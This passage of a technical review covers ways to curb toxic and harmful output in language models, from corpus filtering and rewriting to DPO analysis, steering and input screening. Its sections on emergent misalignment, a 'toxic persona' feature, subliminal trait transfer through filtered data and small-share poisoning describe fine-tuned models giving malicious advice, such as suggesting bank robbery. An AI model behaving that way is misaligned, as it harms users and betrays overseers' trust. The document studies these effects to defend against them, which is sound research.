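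Almost all of the benefit depends on including the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction from sentence labels was only about 7%, 54 percentage points smaller than with it. Prabhumoye and colleagues also warn that anyone who can write the model's prompt can use the toxic label to get toxic text. Labelling is therefore much safer in a service that adds the label itself than in a model whose weights are public.

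They also found that replacing toxic samples with harmless ones slightly improved the models' ability to detect offensive text, by 2.5%, which was more than labelling did. This complicates the common objection that a model needs to read abuse in order to recognise it. Deleting whole toxic documents without replacing them made detection 8% worse. Developers who remove shorter passages and replace them may be able to avoid some of the loss in recognition that Longpre and colleagues found.

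### Rewriting the toxic words

Rewriting is meant to keep the information in a text and lose the abuse. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, do this one passage at a time. They first fine-tune a very small model on hate speech, which makes it good at predicting abusive words. A larger model then receives the passage with an instruction to rewrite it politely. At each token, the method compares the two models' predictions. The more they differ, the more it lowers the scores of the words that the hate-speech model favours. The larger model writes several versions, and the method keeps the one with the highest combined score:

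score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

Toxicity is the Detoxify classifier's score, and similarity is measured by comparing numerical summaries of the two texts' meanings. In the main experiments, λ was 0.5, so low toxicity and similarity counted equally. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.85, while a nearly unchanged version with a toxicity of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.98 scores 0.64.

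Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech in this way and fine-tuned existing models on the result. For GPT2-XL, toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.18. (Their abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, but that was the score of two competing methods.) For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 0.59 to 0.16. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on text rewritten with only an instruction to be polite, without the hate-speech model, lowered it only to 0.48, so most of the reduction came from the word-by-word suppression.

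The fine-tuned models also produced worse text. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for Llama 2, and a measure of how many different word pairs appeared in their continuations fell by about half. This repetition also affects the toxicity result, because 25 similar continuations give a model fewer separate chances to produce toxic text. A repetitive model can therefore get a lower score without being less toxic on average. The study also used Detoxify both to select the rewrites and to score the final models, which favours the method. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the published one. The study tested only fine-tuning on rewritten text, not pretraining.

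Preserving the meaning of hate speech is a doubtful aim. If the original says, "Those filthy islanders steal everything," a rewrite such as "Islanders often take things that aren't theirs" would do well on both parts of the formula but still accuse a whole people of theft. This method works better for text like the tenant's post about deposits, where the insults are separate from the point, than for text whose point is the prejudice.

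### Rewriting what the text teaches

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the message of harmful text as well as its words. They addressed a much wider range of harms than toxicity, including fraud, hacking and physical violence. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of a web corpus, adding one kind of treatment at a time.

The researchers first scored every page for harm from 0 to 5. They ran two classifiers on each page and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Language models can misjudge harm. Llama 3.1, one of the models they tested, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing suggestions of self-harm and exposure to radiation.

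A language model wrote new versions of the pages that scored 1 to 3, explaining why the subject was sensitive in formats such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The new versions total about 100 billion tokens. One original page was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a parent explains to a child that racism led people to do terrible things. It begins with the child describing people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention, and the opening leaves out the town, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. A model trained on this text could learn a decent attitude but less history than the caption contained. Anyone who rewrites a corpus this way should check samples for facts as well as tone.

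The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics of each case, which they call moral education.

The last treatment was a warning tag, a special token inserted at random positions in harmful training text, making up 5% of its length. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful content, so the developer can use the tag's probability to steer the model away from such content. As the model writes, the system compares several possible continuations and checks how probable the tag would be as the next token after each one. It drops the half with the highest tag probabilities and continues with the most likely of the rest. Unlike the label that Prabhumoye and colleagues used, which has to be in the prompt, this tag works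 without appearing in the prompt or the output.

All the versions then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and afterwards they all refused most such requests. To test whether the refusals would last, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives each model's harmful compliance rate after this fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful test requests it carried out.

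| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Also refusals | 25.1% |
| Also moral education | 20.0% |
| Also warning tags, with guided decoding | about 8% |

When removing the harmful pages was the only change, the model was slightly more compliant than one trained on raw text. Each later addition lowered the compliance rate. In the reported figures, the rewritten pages lowered it by 10 points, the refusals by 8.5 and moral education by about 5, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. Its effect may have looked smaller because it was added late, when the rate was already lower.

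The warning tags and guided decoding made the biggest difference, about 12 points, although guided decoding needs extra computing for every token the model generates. They worked only because the tags were in the pretraining data. When the researchers introduced the tags in fine-tuning instead, the rate was about 30%. This is the best evidence in the study for acting before post-training.

The drawbacks are less clear. The four versions averaged about 43% on nine standard tests, but several of those tests were so hard for models of this size that all the versions were close to guessing. A loss of ability could easily go unnoticed. The paper is also inconsistent about over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness, while the results section reports no apparent loss, based on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. A developer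 who adopts the method should measure over-refusal again on a larger set.

### Tone and compliance are different measurements

Maini and colleagues, who reported the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%, measured whether a model carried out requests. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models wrote less toxic text, but they measured the tone of continuations, so the results need not conflict.

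Suppose somebody asks for an email soliciting donations to a fake charity. The reply "Of course! Here is a warm and heartfelt appeal" fails the compliance test, but Perspective would give it a very low toxicity score. "No, and only a crook would ask" passes the compliance test but is rude. Training on polite text could easily make the first reply more likely and the second less likely. The model would then do worse on the compliance test and better on toxicity, and both results would be correct.

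Training on safe text alone might weaken refusals because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it, and Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity. But the difference between the two small models was only five points, and a second training run might shrink it. The much larger fall after the researchers added treated text is harder to attribute to chance.

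What to do with the corpus therefore depends on which failure the developer most wants to prevent. The filtering experiments on C4 are useful to a developer who mainly wants an autocomplete tool to stop insulting people, while the work by Maini and colleagues is more useful to one building an assistant that will receive requests for help with fraud.

### Removing knowledge

Removal works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with biology that could help somebody make a weapon. It compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant text.

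The filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed. The strictest version deleted all the others. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase of training, and deleted about 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, leaving out those that other models could answer without seeing the question. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models got 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format, where the model rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

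The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker, but they think finding enough good text on the subject would be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

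Filtering facts out of the training data gives no protection once those facts are in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A model with a search tool could therefore find what the filter had removed. The researchers could prevent this with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject. But none of their defences worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

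They also tried rewriting the hazardous papers so that the model would learn false information. This worked no better than removing them, and on several tests it raised the model's score. The rewritten papers may have taught the model enough of the vocabulary to guess well. Rewriting may suit sensitive history, but on this evidence, deletion is the better choice for dangerous facts.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

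Deleting whole documents wastes useful text if only a few words in each are unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In "My sister, who takes warfarin for her heart, won the village chess tournament," a document filter has to keep or delete everything, while a token filter can remove just the words about the drug.

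They tried two kinds of token filter. One keeps the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never reach the model. Both are milder than the token penalties that Coalson and colleagues used.

When Rathi and Radford matched token and document filters for how much medical ability they removed, the models with token filters were better at biology, a neighbouring subject. They measured each filter's strength by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model when they replaced tokens with placeholders, and about one thirtieth when they removed documents. Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

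Rathi and Radford found that a model ignorant of medicine can be easier to train to refuse medical questions, depending on how its training data was filtered. After the same refusal training, the placeholder version declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary ones. The version with whole documents removed learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

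### Why removal works better for knowledge than for manner

Rathi and Radford suggest that the placeholder model's task was easy because it only had to tell words it had trained on from words it hadn't. As evidence, they found that their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar. Such a model could refuse all medical questions but would struggle to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer those about another.

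Abuse consists largely of ordinary words. A model that has never read "You belong in a zoo" as an insult has still read about pandas that belong in a zoo and people who belong in a choir. To recognise the insult, it has to understand how the words relate to the person addressed, and removing examples of insults makes that harder to learn.

The same difference affects how easily a model regains what a filter removed. A precise fact, such as the dose of a drug, might appear in only a few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't work it out from general English. But people can express contempt in millions of ways, and it appears in novels, court reports and histories that most filters should keep. A model that can describe a quarrel has most of the ability it needs to produce hostile language itself. Even the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried only roughly halved toxicity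 probability on toxic prompts.

*Deep Ignorance* proposes this as a hypothesis and extends it from rudeness to other propensities, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers then tested two models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxicity and other harms. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was much worse than the unfiltered model at resisting prompts that contained examples of harmful replies.

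These results fit the hypothesis but don't settle it. The biology models were four times as large as the others, the tests were different, and the second test measured compliance rather than rudeness. A direct test would remove a field of knowledge and a style of abuse from the same corpus, then measure how much fine-tuning brought each back. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic and expect their findings to extend to character traits. Their explanation of the refusal result gives some reason to doubt that, because it depends on the removed words being unfamiliar.

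Token filters for toxicity would also start with worse labels than medical filters do. People largely agree on whether "warfarin" is a medical word, but the people who rated toxicity for Welbl and colleagues often disagreed. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their medical labels and found that even a few more made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for some of the errors, but it also filters out more harmless text.

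Some toxic language does depend on specific knowledge. Extremist groups use number codes and invented terms that a reader can't guess from ordinary English. Filtering could probably keep a model from learning these, for the same reason that it works for biology. But the model would then also fail to recognize them in other people's posts, so filtering would be a poor choice for a company that wants the model to moderate a forum.

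### Matching the treatment to the text

Most of these results come from models with fewer than two billion parameters, and none come from a model close to the size of today's leading systems. The downside of keeping toxic text may shrink as models grow, if what Mohri and colleagues found for low-quality text also holds for toxic text. A developer with a large budget should train small models on two or three versions of the corpus, put them through the planned post-training, and compare the finished assistants instead of the base models.

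Without such a test, mild filtering is the safer default for ordinary abuse. It makes the base model less toxic with few drawbacks, and it doesn't rely on later safeguards that somebody might remove. The table lists the cases where another treatment makes more sense, and one corpus may need several treatments.

| Situation | Treatment | Reason | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous facts found in few documents | Remove, by token if the labels are good enough | The ignorance survived 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* | The model can still use the facts if a prompt or search supplies them |
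| Plain abuse, in a model whose weights will be public | Remove at a mild threshold and replace the lost text | Users can switch off steering and leave out labels | The model may recognise abuse less well |
| Plain abuse, in a model that only the developer will run | Consider keeping some, then compare finished assistants | Preference training worked better on the 4chan version of Li and colleagues | The base model is more toxic, and the evidence comes from very small models |
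| Useful information mixed with insults | Rewrite the insulting words | The advice survives | Duller writing, and prejudice that survives in polite words |
| Sensitive subjects presented without context | Rewrite with an explanation | Harmful compliance fell in the tests by Maini and colleagues | Lost or invented facts |
| Toxic text that a moderation model needs to recognise | Keep and label | The model sees both kinds of text and learns which is which | Anyone who controls the prompt can ask for the toxic kind |
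| An assistant that must keep refusing after others fine-tune it | Add refusals, moral education and warning tags | The harmful compliance rate fell to about 8% | Slower generation and an uncertain amount of over-refusal |

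## Screening fine-tuning data and training the model to hold back

Even a base model trained on carefully filtered text can usually write insults. Post-training makes insults less frequent but also introduces new data, and a few thousand bad examples at this stage can change an assistant's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. Many of those examples are polite, so a toxicity classifier will pass them.

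### From good examples to preference pairs

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects conversations in which an assistant behaves well and trains the model to predict the assistant's replies, using the same loss as in pretraining. After training on enough courteous replies to angry customers, the model is most likely to answer an angry message courteously. But because the data contains only good replies, nothing in it marks a sarcastic reply as worse, and the model can remain fairly likely to produce one.

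Preference training supplies the missing comparison. Each example contains a prompt and two replies, one of which a person or another model has chosen as better. For "Where is my parcel?", the better reply might be "It's at the depot and should reach you tomorrow", and the worse one "At the depot, genius." A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[P(better) / P₀(better)] − β log[P(worse) / P₀(worse)])

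P is a reply's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy.

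### Toxic neurons after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small model. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from steering GPT-2 towards toxicity with PPLM. They tested the trained model on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to lead to toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

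Lee and colleagues studied a part of GPT-2 medium that has 4,096 neurons in each layer. When a neuron is active, it adds its own fixed vector to the model's activations, which makes certain words more likely. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Some of these neurons promoted swear words, and others words such as "idiots" and "smug".

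DPO left those vectors almost unchanged. Small changes throughout the network shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less strongly. The model could still produce toxic text, and its toxicity score went back up to 0.458 when the researchers made just seven of the neurons easier to trigger.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later confirmed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the ability survives, but revised the explanation. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activation levels. If quieting those neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this change should have produced most of it. The toxicity scores in the table come from Detoxify.

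| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the reduction came from slight shifts across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, so the improvement is the difference between two large opposing changes. The vectors themselves barely changed in any of the four models, as Lee and colleagues had found in GPT-2.

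A developer therefore can't expect to make a model safe by deleting a few toxic neurons. The results also help explain why later fine-tuning, even on harmless text, can weaken a model's safeguards so quickly. If small changes to the weights can suppress toxic text, other small changes could bring it back.

### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning data that contains no offensive language can still do harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

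Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct and incorrect answers. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a much wider category than toxicity. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any of the incorrect sets, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained only on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

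In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues measured the effect in four open models, using 5,400 bad examples from one subject at a time. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o mini judge the 240 answers. The table shows the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice |
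|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on good advice about the same subjects. None of these versions gave more than one misaligned answer in 240, so the bad advice, not fine-tuning in general, caused the misalignment.

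The bad examples had already been filtered to remove overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, which left advice that was only subtly wrong. In the OpenAI experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Checking the facts or scanning the code for security flaws would be more likely to find the problem in this kind of data than a toxicity filter.

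The exact rates are less certain than the contrast with the controls, because they come from only eight questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies considerably from question to question. The training settings may matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a larger Qwen2.5 model on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, with a tenth of the learning rate that Vetter and colleagues used. That model rarely gave misaligned answers, though the ones it gave still covered a broad range of subjects.

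A developer who tests only refusals could easily miss the problem. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, an affected model can still decline directly harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions about power or society. Tests after fine-tuning should include both harmful requests and open-ended questions, on subjects outside the training data.

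Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. A few mistakes in a large dataset may therefore do no visible harm, though they warn that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares.

A small amount of further training also reversed the effect. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that version remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from an unrelated subject can therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave more of the original fault in place than good data from the same subject.

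### The toxic persona

To find out why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad car advice led it to suggest bank robbery, Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and researchers can steer the model by shifting its activations along that direction. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on the test questions, and steered with each one to see which could cause misalignment.

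The researchers called the most effective feature "toxic persona". It was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and misaligned versions behaved better when steered away from it. Several of the other strongest features related to sarcasm.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from novels, forums and news reports. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, and activating a malicious character easily does this. Such a character also behaves badly in ways that have nothing to do with cars. The steering results are good evidence for this account because they show that the feature can cause the behaviour as well as accompany it.

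The feature may also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, at which point the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who can inspect the model's activations could fine-tune on a sample of new data and check this feature before using the rest.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Steering Gemma 3 towards one of them made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after training on bad medical advice. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's normal role lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Steering towards features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment, so steering alone is unlikely to explain the misaligned answers.

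They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features. The results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and much mockery in blogs and opinion pieces. The next experiment gives developers some reason to be cautious about deleting such pages. Fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 of the human-written documents, tidied up and presented as an assistant's replies, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote based on the same documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers and few incoherent ones.

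The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from how language models write. Either way, generated conversations deserve closer screening than the web pages they were based on. The subject also mattered, since conversations based on random documents had a weaker effect. These experiments cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show whether removing the same pages before pretraining would have stopped the persona from forming.

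### When clean data passes on a trait

An expert can spot bad advice by reading it, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, nothing in the data looks wrong. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the animal, they trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student acquired the same preference. Similar transfer occurred through code and written reasoning, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

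In these experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same model. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can most easily match those numbers by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference. A student with different starting weights would probably match them in some other way.

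Because of this condition, the result applies to filtering only when the data comes from a model closely related to the one being trained, such as when a company trains a new assistant on the outputs of an earlier one built on the same base model. It is not evidence that recipes or court reports written by people can carry hidden toxic traits.

Later studies differ on how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between an OLMo and a Qwen model when one was trained on numbers the other generated, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs chose dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% before training.

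But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models. They trained many students with many settings and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group. The last column gives the typical gain among those students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in the animal's probability |
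|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, but transfer through numbers is usually much weaker without one. The models tested were small base models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage their language ability. Nearly all the traits were favourite animals, so it is uncertain how readily rudeness would transfer. Filtered prose may also transmit more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between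 model families through filtered prose.

Tang and colleagues also tested a kind of training in which the student model generates the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a starting model did not consistently increase the transfer. A filter that checks only the text misses the probabilities of words that don't appear in it. In one version of this training, excluding animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

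Scrambling the data does not reliably block the transfer of traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more precise method that excludes from training the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree. This removes most of the transfer, but a developer has to know which trait to look for.

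It is simpler to use a teacher from an unrelated model family, or to test the teacher thoroughly before it generates any data. The effort is worthwhile if later models will learn from this one, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that a trait faded only slowly when each student became the next teacher.

### Scoring examples by the direction they push

A developer with a million fine-tuning examples needs a way to find harmful ones that contain no insults. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed finding these with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy.

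*Persona Matters* (2026) gives a version of the recipe. The researchers write system prompts that encourage a trait and others that encourage its opposite, then have the model answer 20 questions under both. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the remaining activations:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

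To score a training example, the developer also has the model write its own reply to the same prompt:

score = *v* · (activation on the training reply − activation on the model's own reply)

Suppose the vector represents malice. A training reply measures 4.0 along it, and the model's own reply measures 1.5. The score is the difference, 2.5, so training on the example would probably make the model more malicious. If the model's own reply also measured 4.0, the score would be zero, because the training reply would be no more malicious than what the model already writes.

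Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared the persona-vector score with three alternatives. The simplest leaves out the model's own reply and measures only the training reply. The other two are ordinary influence functions and the researchers' own variant, which estimates an example's influence on the trait direction instead of on a particular output. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simplest method, 142 seconds with the persona-vector score, and more than 19 minutes with either influence method. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days respectively.

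The test datasets were half good examples and half bad ones, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a judge rate its malice from 0 to 100. Removing these examples substantially reduced malice with every dataset. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% often made the model more malicious than training on everything, which suggests that a small share of the examples caused most of the malice.

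The fast methods worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, as bad medical advice does. They were unreliable on mathematics mistakes, and the simplest one sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums don't look malicious, even if training on thousands of them has a bad effect. The researchers' own influence method, which is slower, did best on all four datasets. A developer could therefore use a fast method for the first pass and keep the influence method for technical subjects.

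Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simplest method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8.

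The improvement is encouraging but small on a scale of 100. Some of it may come from shorter training, since malice rose with the amount of data. The more useful finding may be that 19 in 20 conversations added nothing to the model's measured ability, so a developer of a similar assistant can screen data strictly.

Scoring examples one at a time may miss number sequences that pass on a trait, if each sequence shifts the model only slightly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes tracking how far the student model moves along the trait direction during training and limiting that movement.

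### Steering only when the text turns toxic

The same kind of vector can reduce toxicity while the model is writing. Ordinary steering adds it to the activations at every token:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* points from toxic text towards harmless text, and α sets the strength of the steering. Strong steering makes a model worse at ordinary writing, as the experiments with 4chan text showed. Part of the damage is unnecessary, because the model is steered just as strongly when it is writing a recipe as when it is about to insult someone.

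Two earlier methods, CAST and DSAS, steer only when the activations suggest that the text is turning toxic. CAST switches the steering on or off, and DSAS adjusts its strength. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to choose which neurons to steer. In that paper, a neuron is one number in the list *h*.

GAPS applies two tests to each neuron. The first, done once in advance, checks whether the neuron carries information about toxicity. It estimates the chance that a random toxic example activates the neuron more than a random harmless one does. If the chance is 50%, the neuron is uninformative. With 700 examples of each kind, GAPS keeps only neurons for which the estimate is below about 39% or above about 61%.

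The second test runs at every token and checks whether the neuron's current activation is more typical of toxic text or of harmless text. GAPS models each set of activations as a bell curve. If a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with the same spread, GAPS steers it only when its activation is above 1.

The researchers tested two small models on RealToxicityPrompts, drawing 10 continuations per prompt. They report the share of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic, a more direct measure than the benchmark's usual toxicity probability. For each method, they chose the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by no more than 3%.

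| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic continuations, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The best result, 0.48%, came with a rise in Gemma's perplexity from 16.1 to 16.5 and a fall in the average probability it gave to the correct MMLU answer from 0.586 to 0.569, nearly the full 3% allowed. Most of the benefit came from the second test. On Qwen3 with DSAS, that test alone lowered toxicity to 1.86%, which was better than using both. The 0.48% therefore looks more like a favourable case than a typical one, and a developer should try the two tests separately.

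Other researchers have looked for a better steering direction. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, point out that a direction averaged over many toxic examples also picks up whatever else those examples have in common. They use influence functions to give more weight to the examples that best express toxicity. They report that this suppresses toxicity better than earlier methods of the same type, with little loss of general ability.

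Yang and colleagues used their analysis of DPO to design a way of editing activations that needs no preference training. At one setting, it reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four of their models. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences scored 6% to 11% lower than after DPO on how well they matched the real text. An evaluation that measured only toxicity and perplexity would have overstated how well the method worked.

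GAPS's second test treats toxic and harmless text as equally common, which would be a weakness in a real product. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could change this. In the example with averages of 2 and 0, if both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, GAPS would steer the neuron in 84% of toxic contexts but also in 16% of harmless ones. If only one context in a hundred were toxic, adjusting for that would raise the cutoff from 1 to about 3.3. GAPS would then steer the neuron in almost no harmless contexts, but in only about 10% of toxic ones. The best setting is probably somewhere in between, because CAST or DSAS will already have screened out many of the harmless contexts before GAPS is applied.

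## Screening prompts before the model answers

An input filter checks a prompt and decides whether the model should answer it. Most input filters don't need access to the model's weights, so a company can use one with a model it only rents. Users send chatbots many toxic messages. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, describes a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from several chatbot services, 2.9% of users' messages were toxic.

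### What to screen, and with what

A prompt can contain text from several sources, and the best response to a flag depends on where the text came from.

| Text | What to look for | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | Requests for insults or threats | Decline, or ask what the user needs |
| The conversation so far | A harmful request spread over several messages | Decline the latest step, or check later replies more strictly |
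| Uploaded files | Abuse that the user wants the model to continue | Usually keep the file and check the reply |
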